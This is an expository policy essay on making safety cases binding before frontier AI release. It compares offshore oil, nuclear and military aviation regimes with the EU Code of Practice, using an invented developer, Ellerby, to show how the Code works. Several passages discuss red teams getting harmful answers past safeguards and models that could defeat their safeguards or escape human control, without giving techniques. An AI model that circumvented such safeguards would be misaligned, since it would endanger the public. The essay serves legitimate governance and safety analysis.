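# Safety cases as a legal condition for releasing frontier AI models

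## What a safety case is and what would make it binding

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Companies write them for nuclear plants, railways, military equipment and self-driving cars, usually before a large decision such as whether to build or operate the system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the method's formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

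The idea reached the governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in 2024. In March, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) set out in *Safety Cases* how a developer could argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They did so partly because a California bill of the time asked developers for a "positive safety determination", and they found such demands too vague to act on. In October, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explained in *Safety cases for frontier AI* how companies and regulators might use the method. Both papers predate the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to give their reasons for releasing a model, and the American state laws that followed. Under all such instruments, it remains an open question whether a developer may still release a model when the case for its safety is poor or missing.

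### The parts of a case, with an example

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: scope, objective, argument and evidence. The scope specifies which system the case covers, who can use it and how long the case holds. The objective defines what "safe enough" means. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that, if all true, show it has been met. The evidence supports those claims and can include test results, expert judgement or records of how the company trained the model. A list of test results is not a safety case without an explanation of why those results make the harm unlikely.

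Suppose a developer wants to show that its chatbot cannot materially help a novice make a pathogen. Two words in that sentence need work before any testing starts. For "novice", Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, require at least one college course in the life sciences but no completed degree. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Other researchers draw the line elsewhere, and a result for one group need not hold for another. For "materially", Gupta and colleagues count only what the model adds to public tools such as web search. The developer could therefore write its case like this:

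- Top claim: access to the chatbot does not materially raise a novice's chance of making a pathogen, compared with access to the internet alone.
  - Desk claim: the chatbot does not make novices much better at the reading, planning and design.
  - Laboratory claim: the chatbot does not help more novices finish the practical work.
  - Currency claim: the models in those tests were as capable as the one the developer now wants to release.

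Recent evidence casts doubt on the desk claim. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with science and programming experience did coding and other computer-based tasks. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. But the choice of task matters. Gupta and colleagues had novices write whole attack plans, which experts graded without knowing who had used the model, and confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

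The laboratory claim is better supported. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, attempting five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), against five in the other group (6.6%). With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated a gain of about 1.4-fold on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

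A developer could now drop the desk claim and argue that laboratory work is the bottleneck, because good plans are no use to a novice who cannot carry them out. That argument is reasonable, but it also assumes that the novice cannot get someone more skilled to do the practical work, which neither study tested.

For a leading developer in late 2026, the case would fail on the currency claim, because the laboratory trial covers models from the middle of 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September, reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that the company had set as the mark of notable ability. The model scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Anthropic finds it hard to be certain, but treats the model as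 able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. None of these automated tests takes place in a laboratory, so they do not prove that a novice would now succeed there. But the developer bears the burden of proof, and it would need a new laboratory trial to support the claim.

### What a sketch lacks

Most published safety cases for AI are sketches, which outline a possible argument but lack some of the premises or evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, adopted the format in 2024 because nobody could yet write full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the time. It wanted sketches to be detailed even where the details were guesses, because flaws are easier to find in a detailed argument.

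*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) has obvious gaps. The developer is hypothetical, the harm is "class X", the route to it is "pathway Y", and the acceptable level of risk is given only as T. The developer has one month to react to new dangers, a figure the paper describes as an arbitrary stand-in. A finished case would name the model, the harm and the route, replace T with a number or at least a firm description, and contain results from the model in question. The pathogen example above also falls short of this standard, since its evidence comes from other companies' models and "materially" still has no figure attached.

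Feakins and colleagues think AI safety case sketches have a deeper problem than missing numbers. They argue that the sketches mostly concern whether anyone can find something wrong with a finished model. In their field, a safety case begins with a system's design and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one step. Buhl and colleagues did recommend starting the case during development and updating it after release, so AI safety cases need not be limited to the finished model. The criticism still matters for law, because a rule that accepts a document written in the last weeks before release gives a company little reason to start earlier.

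Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of, and may create a false sense of safety in a technology that changes this fast. Completing the sketch would not remove this doubt. Fixed rules cannot rule out such risks either, so the doubt seems more a reason to be modest about any approval than a reason to prefer another format.

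### Two ways to argue that a model is safe enough

The pathogen example is an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the model is not capable of the harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues give the usual steps. A red team (people whose job is to attack the system) works out how someone could cause the harm with an unrestricted model, then designs simpler tasks that any such attacker would have to complete. The developer trains the model specifically to do those tasks, and if it still fails, infers that it is not capable of the harm. The inference depends on the red team being about as inventive as real attackers, and on the model not gaining the ability later, for instance when users connect it to other software.

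Once a model can do the dangerous thing, the developer has to argue that its safeguards prevent the harm. The 2025 example by Clymer and colleagues shows how this could work for a chatbot with trained refusals, filters on questions and answers, identity checks and account bans. Experts write a set of harmful requests. A red team tries to get useful answers past the safeguards, and the developer records how long each success takes. The developer then makes three estimates of the risk from novices: without the chatbot, with an unprotected chatbot, and with the protected one. Each estimate combines a novice's chance of success after a given amount of time with how much time novices are willing to spend. Safeguards lower the risk by using up that time. The result to compare with the threshold is the difference

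added risk = risk with the protected chatbot − risk without the chatbot,

and the developer does not release the model if the added risk is above T. After release the red team keeps working, and the developer must repair the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate reaches T.

This argument has more ways to fail than an inability argument. It depends on red-team members who are at least as able as the attackers, a model that behaves in tests as it does in use, and safeguards that stay in place. A thief who copies the model bypasses all the safeguards. Anthropic makes this type of argument for Fable 5.1 and concludes that the remaining risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons is low but not negligible. It also offers the same model with looser safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.1, but only to vetted users. The scope of a safety case therefore matters, because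 the same model weights need a different justification for each release.

The 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues included two further types of argument for models that could defeat their safeguards. One is that the model reliably behaves well, and the other is that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses only arguments from inability and safeguards to address misuse by people.

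### The criterion and the decision

An acceptance criterion is the standard that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk. An acceptance decision is someone's judgement that a particular model meets that standard. A law can make different people responsible for setting the criterion and making the decision, or it can leave both unspecified.

Whether the models in the laboratory trial pass depends on the criterion. The models of mid-2025 pass if the standard is "no statistically significant rise in the number of novices who finish", but fail if it is "we are confident that the chatbot does not double a novice's success rate", because the interval runs up to 2.62. The significance standard is also, perversely, easier to meet with a smaller trial, which is less likely to detect a rise. A developer may also change the comparison. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes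 a small trial in which novices got less help from Beam than from a rival's model, Kimi K3. The company used the result to judge how much risk releasing Beam would add, while acknowledging that the difference was not statistically significant. Beam could pass such a comparison even if both models helped novices much more than the internet does.

Even when acceptable risk is expressed as a number, someone must choose the number. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues gave 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the period of a model's use, with thousands of deaths as one possible definition of catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues used one in ten million per year for an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Both figures are illustrations, but for a model in use for a year they differ by a factor of ten thousand. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the regulator sets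 the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier AI companies mostly set their own thresholds, usually based on what a model can do rather than how likely harm is.

### Five questions for any rule

Whether a law or code makes safety cases binding depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Must the developer make a case? Test scores or a general company policy on risk do not amount to one, since neither argues that a particular model is safe enough.
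2. Who sets the acceptance criterion? If the developer does, a reviewer should at least be able to reject the choice.
3. Who checks the evidence? Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to repeat some of the tests, which takes access to the model as well as to the document.
4. Who makes the acceptance decision, and is it made before release?
5. What happens if the developer releases the model anyway? The answer could be a fine, a forced withdrawal, liability for later harm, or nothing.

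A duty to write a safety case is separate from a deployment gate, a rule that forbids release until the developer has met a stated condition. Two hypothetical rules show the difference. Under a filing rule, a developer must send the regulator a safety case on the day it releases a frontier model, and the regulator may read the case but cannot restrict the model. Buhl and colleagues discussed a similar arrangement as a way for regulators to gain experience. Under an exam rule, nobody may release a frontier model that matches or exceeds the experts' average score of 0.221 on the virology test when a government laboratory runs it without safeguards.

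| | Filing rule | Exam rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer make a case? | Yes | No |
| Who sets the criterion? | The developer | The legislature |
| Who checks the evidence? | Nobody has to | The government laboratory produces it |
| Who decides, and when? | The developer, whenever it likes | The laboratory, before release |
| What if the developer releases anyway? | A fine for filing nothing; no penalty for a bad case | The release is illegal |

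The filing rule could lead to excellent documents without ever stopping a model. The exam rule would stop models, but its test is crude. It would bar Fable 5.1 however good its safeguards were, and it would allow a model with little knowledge of virology but extensive knowledge of nerve agents. Nuclear regulators combine a documented case with a binding decision, approving the safety case before they grant a licence.

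A legislature could also forbid release until the developer itself has concluded in writing that the risk is acceptable. This is a deployment gate, because releasing a model without that written conclusion would break the law. But a developer could still release its model after a poor assessment, unless someone outside the company had the power to reject its criterion, evidence or conclusion.

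## How regulators accept safety cases in oil, nuclear power and aviation

In Britain, operating an offshore oil or gas platform without an accepted safety case is an offence. The platform's operator writes the case, and a government regulator assesses it.

The regime grew out of the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed a North Sea platform run by the oil company Occidental and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a judge, led the public inquiry, and the energy secretary summarised its report in Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly, and some of the deficiencies they found had led to successful prosecutions of Occidental. Cullen nevertheless concluded that senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe, and that the government had paid too little attention to how the company managed safety.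 Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp argue in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* that the detailed rules of the time encouraged companies to comply with a list instead of assessing the risks of their own platforms.

Cullen made 106 recommendations. He said that operators should write a safety case for every installation, and that no new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its case. He also recommended moving responsibility from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which should employ specialist inspectors. Staffing was disputed in the debate. An opposition MP said that the department had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. The energy secretary replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, so the two were evidently counting different staff. He also said that the department had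 raised pay by 23% because it faced strong competition for skilled people.

### From design to acceptance offshore

The first regulations date from 1992, and the current ones are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. Under regulation 17, the operator of a production platform "must ensure that it is not operated in external waters unless" the operator has prepared a safety case and sent it to the competent authority at least six months before starting (the authority may allow less), and "the competent authority has accepted the safety case". For oil and gas, the competent authority is HSE acting jointly with a government minister.

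In practice the process runs as follows:

1. The operator notifies the regulator of the design while there is still time to change it. The operator need not follow the regulator's comments, but ignoring them may lead to a refusal later.
2. The operator writes the case. The company must show that its management system will keep the installation within the law, that it has arrangements for audit, that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and that it has measures to control the risks.
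3. An independent verifier examines the equipment whose failure could cause a major accident. Nobody may verify work for which they are or were responsible.
4. HSE's specialists assess the case and send the operator written "issue notes". The most serious kind blocks acceptance until the operator resolves the problem.
5. HSE's senior managers decide. An operator can appeal to the minister against a refusal, but the refusal stands in the meantime.
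6. The operator must then run the installation as the case describes, and can face criminal proceedings if it does not. It must review the case at least every five years, and material changes need fresh acceptance.

The regulator can also demand revisions at any time. If it rejects the operator's revisions, it can suspend the case, and the installation must then stop operating.

The law sets the acceptance criterion, so an operator cannot pass by choosing a lenient threshold of its own. Operators must reduce the risk of major accidents to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). British courts take this to mean that a company must adopt a precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A company must therefore fit a cheap valve that prevents a plausible explosion, but need not rebuild a platform to remove a tiny remaining risk. Under HSE's guidance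 to inspectors on the previous version of the rules, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a case is deficient if further risk reduction is reasonably practicable.

Under the same guidance, acceptance is a matter of professional judgement and "does not mean that the installation is safe". Operators have to show, but not prove, that they control the risks. Inspectors base their decision on the safety case and the operator's clarifications, without verifying the facts behind them. The independent verifier and later inspections check the installation itself. HSE now holds more than 340 offshore installations and onshore pipeline networks to their accepted cases, according to its *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025*.

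### No refusals, but many changes

Existing platforms could keep running without an accepted case until 30 November 1995. Baily (1996), who worked at HSE, reports in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that HSE had accepted 225 cases for existing installations by that date and refused none.

Baily adds that HSE accepted many cases only after operators had committed to major improvements. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by March 1995 the agency had sent operators 588 issue notes of the two most serious kinds. In a limited sample of cases, about 10% of issue notes led to engineering changes or significant changes in management, at costs from about £10,000 to £8 million in the examples HSE lists. The rest led to clarifications or further information. The owner of one drilling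 rig failed to show that the risks to people on board were tolerable and did not commit to upgrading it. The owner withdrew the case and stopped marketing the rig in the UK, so the requirement kept at least one installation out without a formal refusal.

The deadline probably weakened the scrutiny. HSE had accepted only 89 cases by the end of March 1995, so it must have accepted the other 136 in eight months. Baily acknowledges that operators did not have time to finish all the necessary improvements, and that HSE accepted many cases on the basis of a programme of future work. Refusal would have meant shutting down platforms that were already producing oil, which is harder for a regulator than stopping a new installation from starting.

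### Nuclear licensing and its numerical targets

Britain also forbids anyone to operate a nuclear power station without a site licence, under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches conditions to each licence, including one that requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. ONR can divide construction and commissioning into stages and forbid the company to start the next stage without its consent.

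ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) sets numerical targets that inspectors use to judge a safety case. Most targets have two levels. The "basic safety level" is the risk that a new plant should not exceed. The "basic safety objective" is a much lower risk, below which inspectors need not normally seek further safety improvements.

| Risk from accidents at the site | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
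|---|---|---|
| Death of a given person off the site | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 1 million per year |
| An accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 10 million per year |

Suppose a company estimates the chance of an accident with 100 or more deaths at one in a million per year. That risk is ten times lower than the basic level and ten times higher than the objective. The company must then show that no further improvement is reasonably practicable. The legal duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable applies even below the objective, so the regulator uses the numbers as a guide and still has to use judgement.

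The company's engineers estimate how often a sequence of failures would release radiation by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Specialists at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation can challenge the rates, the sequences and any omissions.

### Whether these regimes prevent accidents

HSE's 1995 evaluation estimated that the offshore regime could cut the risk of death by about 70%. The estimate uses operators' own forecasts from 13 safety cases that contained enough data. On those installations, planned improvements were expected to reduce deaths from a total of 4 a year to 1.19, with three old platforms accounting for 82% of the reduction. HSE warned that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause, since companies had begun making changes straight after Piper Alpha. A year later, Baily attributed the 70% to the safety case regime without repeating that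 warning.

Counts of oil and gas leaks are better evidence, because a leak can lead to an explosion and companies have to report it. Acheampong and colleagues analysed leaks on UK installations from 1995 to 2011. After adjusting for the age, type and location of installations, they found a fall of about 3.2% a year, which they credit to the companies and the regulator. Their data support a weaker conclusion, because the series starts in the year the regime came fully into force and so can't be compared with earlier years. The downward trend is also no longer statistically significant once they include the oil price. When they estimate each year separately, leaks stay within about 10% of their 1995 level until 2005 and are about 40% below it by 2008. But the estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, so the yearly figures deserve little weight.

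Provisional figures in *Quarterly HCR Stats Q4 2023* (2024) and *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), both from the industry's trade body, OEUK, include two major leaks in 2022 and none in the following three years, although two leaks from 2023 were still unclassified. Leaks in the next category down, "significant", numbered 20 in both 2022 and 2023, 27 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, with no clear trend. HSE warned the industry in 2018 about stagnating safety performance, according to its *Process safety leadership findings of Energy Division inspection programme* (2025).

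No accident on a UK offshore installation since 1988 has come close to Piper Alpha, but disasters on that scale are too rare for this to be strong evidence that safety cases work. Britain had produced oil or gas offshore for about 20 years before the disaster, and 38 years have passed since. If such disasters happened at random once every 20 years on average, the chance of going 38 years without one would still be about 15%. Buhl and colleagues likewise conclude that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases in general work, that such evidence is hard to produce, and that practitioners mostly believe in them.

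### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that escaped fuel had most likely touched a very hot air duct. The danger came from design decisions made decades earlier. The Nimrod's safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, should have exposed the danger.

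BAE Systems wrote the safety case, the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence accepted it. Haddon-Cave found serious failings in all three. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ endorsed the work without checking it properly. The project team later classed the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct as tolerable. These errors stemmed from a shared assumption that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe, and people treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it.

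The Nimrod's safety case nominally had an author, an independent checker and someone to decide whether to accept it, as an offshore platform's does. But the Ministry of Defence was accepting a case for its own aircraft, which it wanted to keep flying. Haddon-Cave recommended an independent airworthiness regulator, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written with the people who operate the equipment. He also suggested calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.

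The offshore oil industry had the same paperwork problem as the military. In 1996, Baily noticed that onshore project teams and consultants wrote many offshore safety cases, and that the consultants left once the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted the cases. Workers found the documents hard to relate to their jobs. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers for HSE's evaluation, more than one in five thought that HSE wrote the safety cases.

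### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe will be prone to confirmation bias. They will look for evidence that it is safe and overlook or explain away evidence that it is not. In traditional hazard analysis, engineers instead assume that an accident can happen and work out how. An engineer working out how a Nimrod could catch fire would have had good reason to look for places where fuel could meet a hot duct, while one trying to show that the aircraft was safe could point to its record over many years of service.

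One of practitioners' two main replies is that Leveson describes bad safety cases, which their own field also condemns. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who developed a widely used notation for safety arguments, warned in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008) of "apologetic" cases, which justify a finished design because changing it would cost too much. A good case starts with a hazard analysis, so writing one requires the work that Leveson wants.

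The other reply is to make looking for errors part of the method. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University developed a form of argument in which the writers of a safety case list the reasons each claim might be false, called defeaters. Confidence in a claim grows only as the writers eliminate its defeaters. One defeater for the claim that a fuel pipe will not leak is that its seals harden with age, so the writers must produce evidence about old seals.

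Listing defeaters should help, but a company with a deadline may still list only the ones it can eliminate. Leveson's objection therefore seems strongest where the author's conclusion is final, and weaker where an outsider who can refuse the case looks for what the author missed. The offshore regime cannot remove the author's bias, but HSE's assessors have a reason to correct for it, and they did challenge operators. About 40% of issue notes in the sample concerned hazard analysis and risk assessment.

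### What frontier AI lacks

An outsider can correct a safety case only if the system's design is known, among other conditions. Engineers chose every pipe and wall on an oil platform, so an assessor can trace how a leak might reach a flame. Investigators traced the first explosion on Piper Alpha to a leak at a pump that workers had restarted after maintenance. AI developers train their models instead of designing them part by part, and cannot yet reliably trace a model's behaviour to its causes.

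Frontier AI also has no record of catastrophes or near misses comparable to the decades of leak data that offshore operators can use to calculate how often failures occur. HSE questioned the quality of even some of the offshore data, for example on collisions with ships. Past data would also be a poor guide to misuse of AI, because attackers adapt to safeguards.

A government could do more about expertise. HSE had specialists who could tell an operator that its risk calculation was wrong, and Britain recruited them by creating a new division and offering higher pay. Buhl and colleagues think that AI regulators and developers still need to build the capacity to review safety cases. In 1990 the energy secretary's difficulty was that the industry wanted the same people, and this competition is probably worse in AI.

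The pace of change in AI is harder to fix. Offshore operators submit a safety case six months before operations begin and may go five years before a full review. British regulators assessed the EPR, the reactor design for Hinkley Point C, from 2007 to 2012. In AI, the laboratory trial of novices was out of date in little more than a year. A legislature could also make AI developers wait six months. Most of the evidence about one fixed model would still be valid after the wait, but assessors would have to start again with each successor, and successors often arrive within months.

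Offshore regulators can also correct their mistakes. If HSE accepts a poor case, it can suspend the case later, which stops the platform from operating. The same power would work for an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and suspending the case would not stop people from running those copies.

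## How the EU Code of Practice makes a developer decide whether to proceed

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The Code of Practice describes one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote its Safety and Security chapter, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten Commitments, divided into more detailed Measures. The drafters expected the rules to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

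A company that signs the Code decides for itself how much risk is acceptable and whether each of its models meets that standard. It may not release a model that fails. It must explain its decision to the AI Office, the body within the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

### Choosing the standard

A signatory starts by writing a safety framework, a document that sets out how it will assess risks and what it will do about them. Under Measure 1.1, the framework must include the company's risk acceptance criteria and the safeguards it would need at each level of risk. The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. It must state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, but this doesn't require it to consult them.

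Under Measure 4.1, a signatory defines risk tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do. It must be able to measure whether a model has reached a tier, and at least one tier must be one the model has not reached. It must also explain how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method ensures that the risk is acceptable. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of populations or important decision-makers. For other risks, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

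METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers sample wording for a hypothetical developer. A simpler invented case shows how the Measures fit together. Suppose a company called Ellerby wants to release a model, Ellerby 3. Its safety team writes 100 tasks that involve planning and troubleshooting work with dangerous viruses. Its executives then approve three tiers, based on how many tasks the model can complete without safeguards.

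| Tier | Tasks completed | Ellerby's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 40 | Release with ordinary safeguards |
| 2 | 40 to 69 | Release only if specialist attackers need at least 40 hours to get a full answer past the safeguards |
| 3 | 70 or more | Do not release |

Ellerby justifies the limit of 70 by arguing that a model below it makes too many mistakes to guide a novice through a whole project. A biologist might think that 50 is already too high. The Code gives no figure to settle this, and its glossary does not define "acceptable". The tiers do have to be "appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. This limits which tiers a signatory can choose, although the signatory is the first to judge whether they are appropriate.

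The rule that one tier must lie above the model requires the company to consider a more dangerous model than the one it is releasing, but does not require it to treat any tier as too dangerous to release. Ellerby's third tier rules out release only because Ellerby chose to write it that way. If a later model completed 75 tasks, Ellerby could add a fourth tier at 90 and declare the third acceptable with better safeguards. It would have to justify the new tiers and record in a changelog how and why it had changed them.

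AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) says companies must decide in advance which levels of risk are acceptable. That should make it harder for them to move a limit after seeing the results. Ellerby must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model falls under the systemic-risk rules, and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval, so the Office should have it at least a week before release.

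The deadline for updates is looser. Ellerby must send the AI Office any update within five business days of approving it, but the Code does not set a minimum interval between an update and a release. The two-week rule might also cover updates, but the text is unclear. If it does not, a company could raise a limit after seeing its model's score and release the model the same week, with only the changelog to show the change.

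### Adding a safety margin

Ellerby's testers find that without safeguards the model completes 62 tasks. Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin, an allowance for error, so Ellerby can't simply compare 62 with 70. The margin must reflect the chance that the model will become more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that people will get round its safeguards. A signatory should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been.

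Ellerby adds three tasks to the model's score for abilities that its testers may have missed and three for later improvements, such as better software tools around the model. The adjusted score is 68, which puts the model in the second tier. With a margin of ten tasks instead of six, the score would be 72 and Ellerby's own rules would forbid release. The company must describe its margin to the AI Office, but the Code does not set its size. A signatory with strict tiers can therefore make them less strict in practice by choosing a small margin.

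In the second tier, the outcome depends on the safeguards. Ellerby hires a red team of specialists, who need 60 hours to get a full answer past the filters. Ellerby halves that figure to 30 hours because attackers may find faster methods later. That is below the required 40 hours, so the biological risk is unacceptable by Ellerby's own standard.

A signatory must judge each systemic risk it has identified, and then the overall risk. A model that is close to the limit on biology, cyberattacks and loss of control could be more dangerous than one that is close only on biology. The Code has no method for combining the risks, so here too the company has to choose one and justify it.

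### Stopping, repairing and trying again

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". Under Measure 4.1, the developer, as signatory, makes that determination itself.

Ellerby is not yet allowed to release its model. It adds a second filter and stricter identity checks, and then has to identify, analyse and judge the risks again. This time the red team needs 100 hours. Half of that is 50 hours, which is above the limit, so Ellerby accepts the risk.

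If the model had already been on the market, Ellerby would have had to restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. The same duty applies when a company can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, so Ellerby could not wait for that to happen. For a model with published weights, a recall would come too late, so Ellerby would have to rely almost entirely on its judgement before release.

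The Code is less specific about who in the company should make the decision. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring risks, and for checking that the whole process is adequate. One way to comply is to have a board committee oversee the process while an executive, such as the head of research or product, manages the risks. Another executive, who does not run research or product development, monitors the work. The Code does not require any of these people to be the one who accepts the risk. At Ellerby, the chief executive decides on the advice of the chief risk officer. The Code would also allow Ellerby to give the decision to the head of product, who may have the most to gain from an early release.

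Measure 4.2 also covers development and internal use, but the assessment required then is less thorough. A signatory must complete a full assessment at least before release and after certain later events. During development, it must run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points it has chosen and justified. If the results are worrying, it should assess the model more deeply or carry out the full process. Ellerby would thus have to stop training a model if it found the risks unacceptable, but the lighter tests might miss those risks.

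### Explaining the decision to the AI Office

Ellerby now writes a Model Report, the document in which a signatory tells the AI Office why it judged a model's risks acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires three things, which Ellerby's report might cover as follows.

1. **A detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins.** Ellerby explains that the model completes 62 tasks, or 68 with the margin. The safeguards withstood specialists for 100 hours, or 50 with the margin. Ellerby also explains why a delay of that length would put off the attackers it is worried about.
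2. **The reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.** One is that an improved version completes 64 tasks, since the margin of six would take it to 70. Another is that someone finds a way past the safeguards in less than 40 hours.
3. **A description of how the company made the decision, including any influence from outsiders.** Ellerby reports that its chief executive decided, that an independent testing company's results informed the decision, and that no government was involved.

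Other Measures require Ellerby to report all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, explain how it ran the tests, and compare the model's risks with and without safeguards. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and provide more if the AI Office asks. Random selection stops Ellerby from showing only the answers that make the model look harmless. Ellerby must also attach any available reports from the independent evaluators whom the Code normally requires a signatory to involve.

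Under Measure 7.7, a signatory must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the company releases the model. The signatory may deliver it on the day of release and need not wait for a reply, whereas a British offshore operator has to wait for the regulator to accept its safety case.

A signatory can also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. It must then send an interim report without delay, with the justification under Measure 7.2 and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. The test results and external reports can follow later. The public could therefore be using Ellerby 3 for about three weeks before the AI Office could check Ellerby's reasoning against the full evidence. The AI Office's opinion affects the timetable only at this point in the process, when it judges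 whether the company is acting in good faith rather than whether the model is safe.

### When the company must reconsider

A justification can go out of date, as the laboratory trial of novices did. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. This could be a serious incident, a near miss, new uses of the model, or better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. An incident with another company's model can be enough if the two models are similar.

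Suppose that two months after release, Ellerby wants to connect its model to software for designing DNA sequences. Because this is a deliberate change that could materially alter what the model can do, Ellerby must repeat the full assessment and update its report before customers get the new tool.

A month later, an outside researcher publishes a method that defeats the filters in five hours. Ellerby listed this kind of failure as a condition that would invalidate its justification, so it has to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time". In the meantime, Measure 4.2 requires the company to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary and repair the safeguards, because five hours is far below Ellerby's limit of 40. A precise list of conditions makes it harder for Ellerby to deny that its justification has failed, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to keep the list vague.

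Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. Because developers release new models so often, the second exception could remove many of these updates, but signatories must still respond to new evidence.

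### Models that resemble an earlier one

Developers often release smaller or slightly altered versions of a model they have already assessed. Appendix 2 reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

To serve as a reference, a model must either have completed the full process, with its Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published. The company must know the reference model well enough to make the comparison. Samwald and colleagues assume it does if it developed the model itself. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

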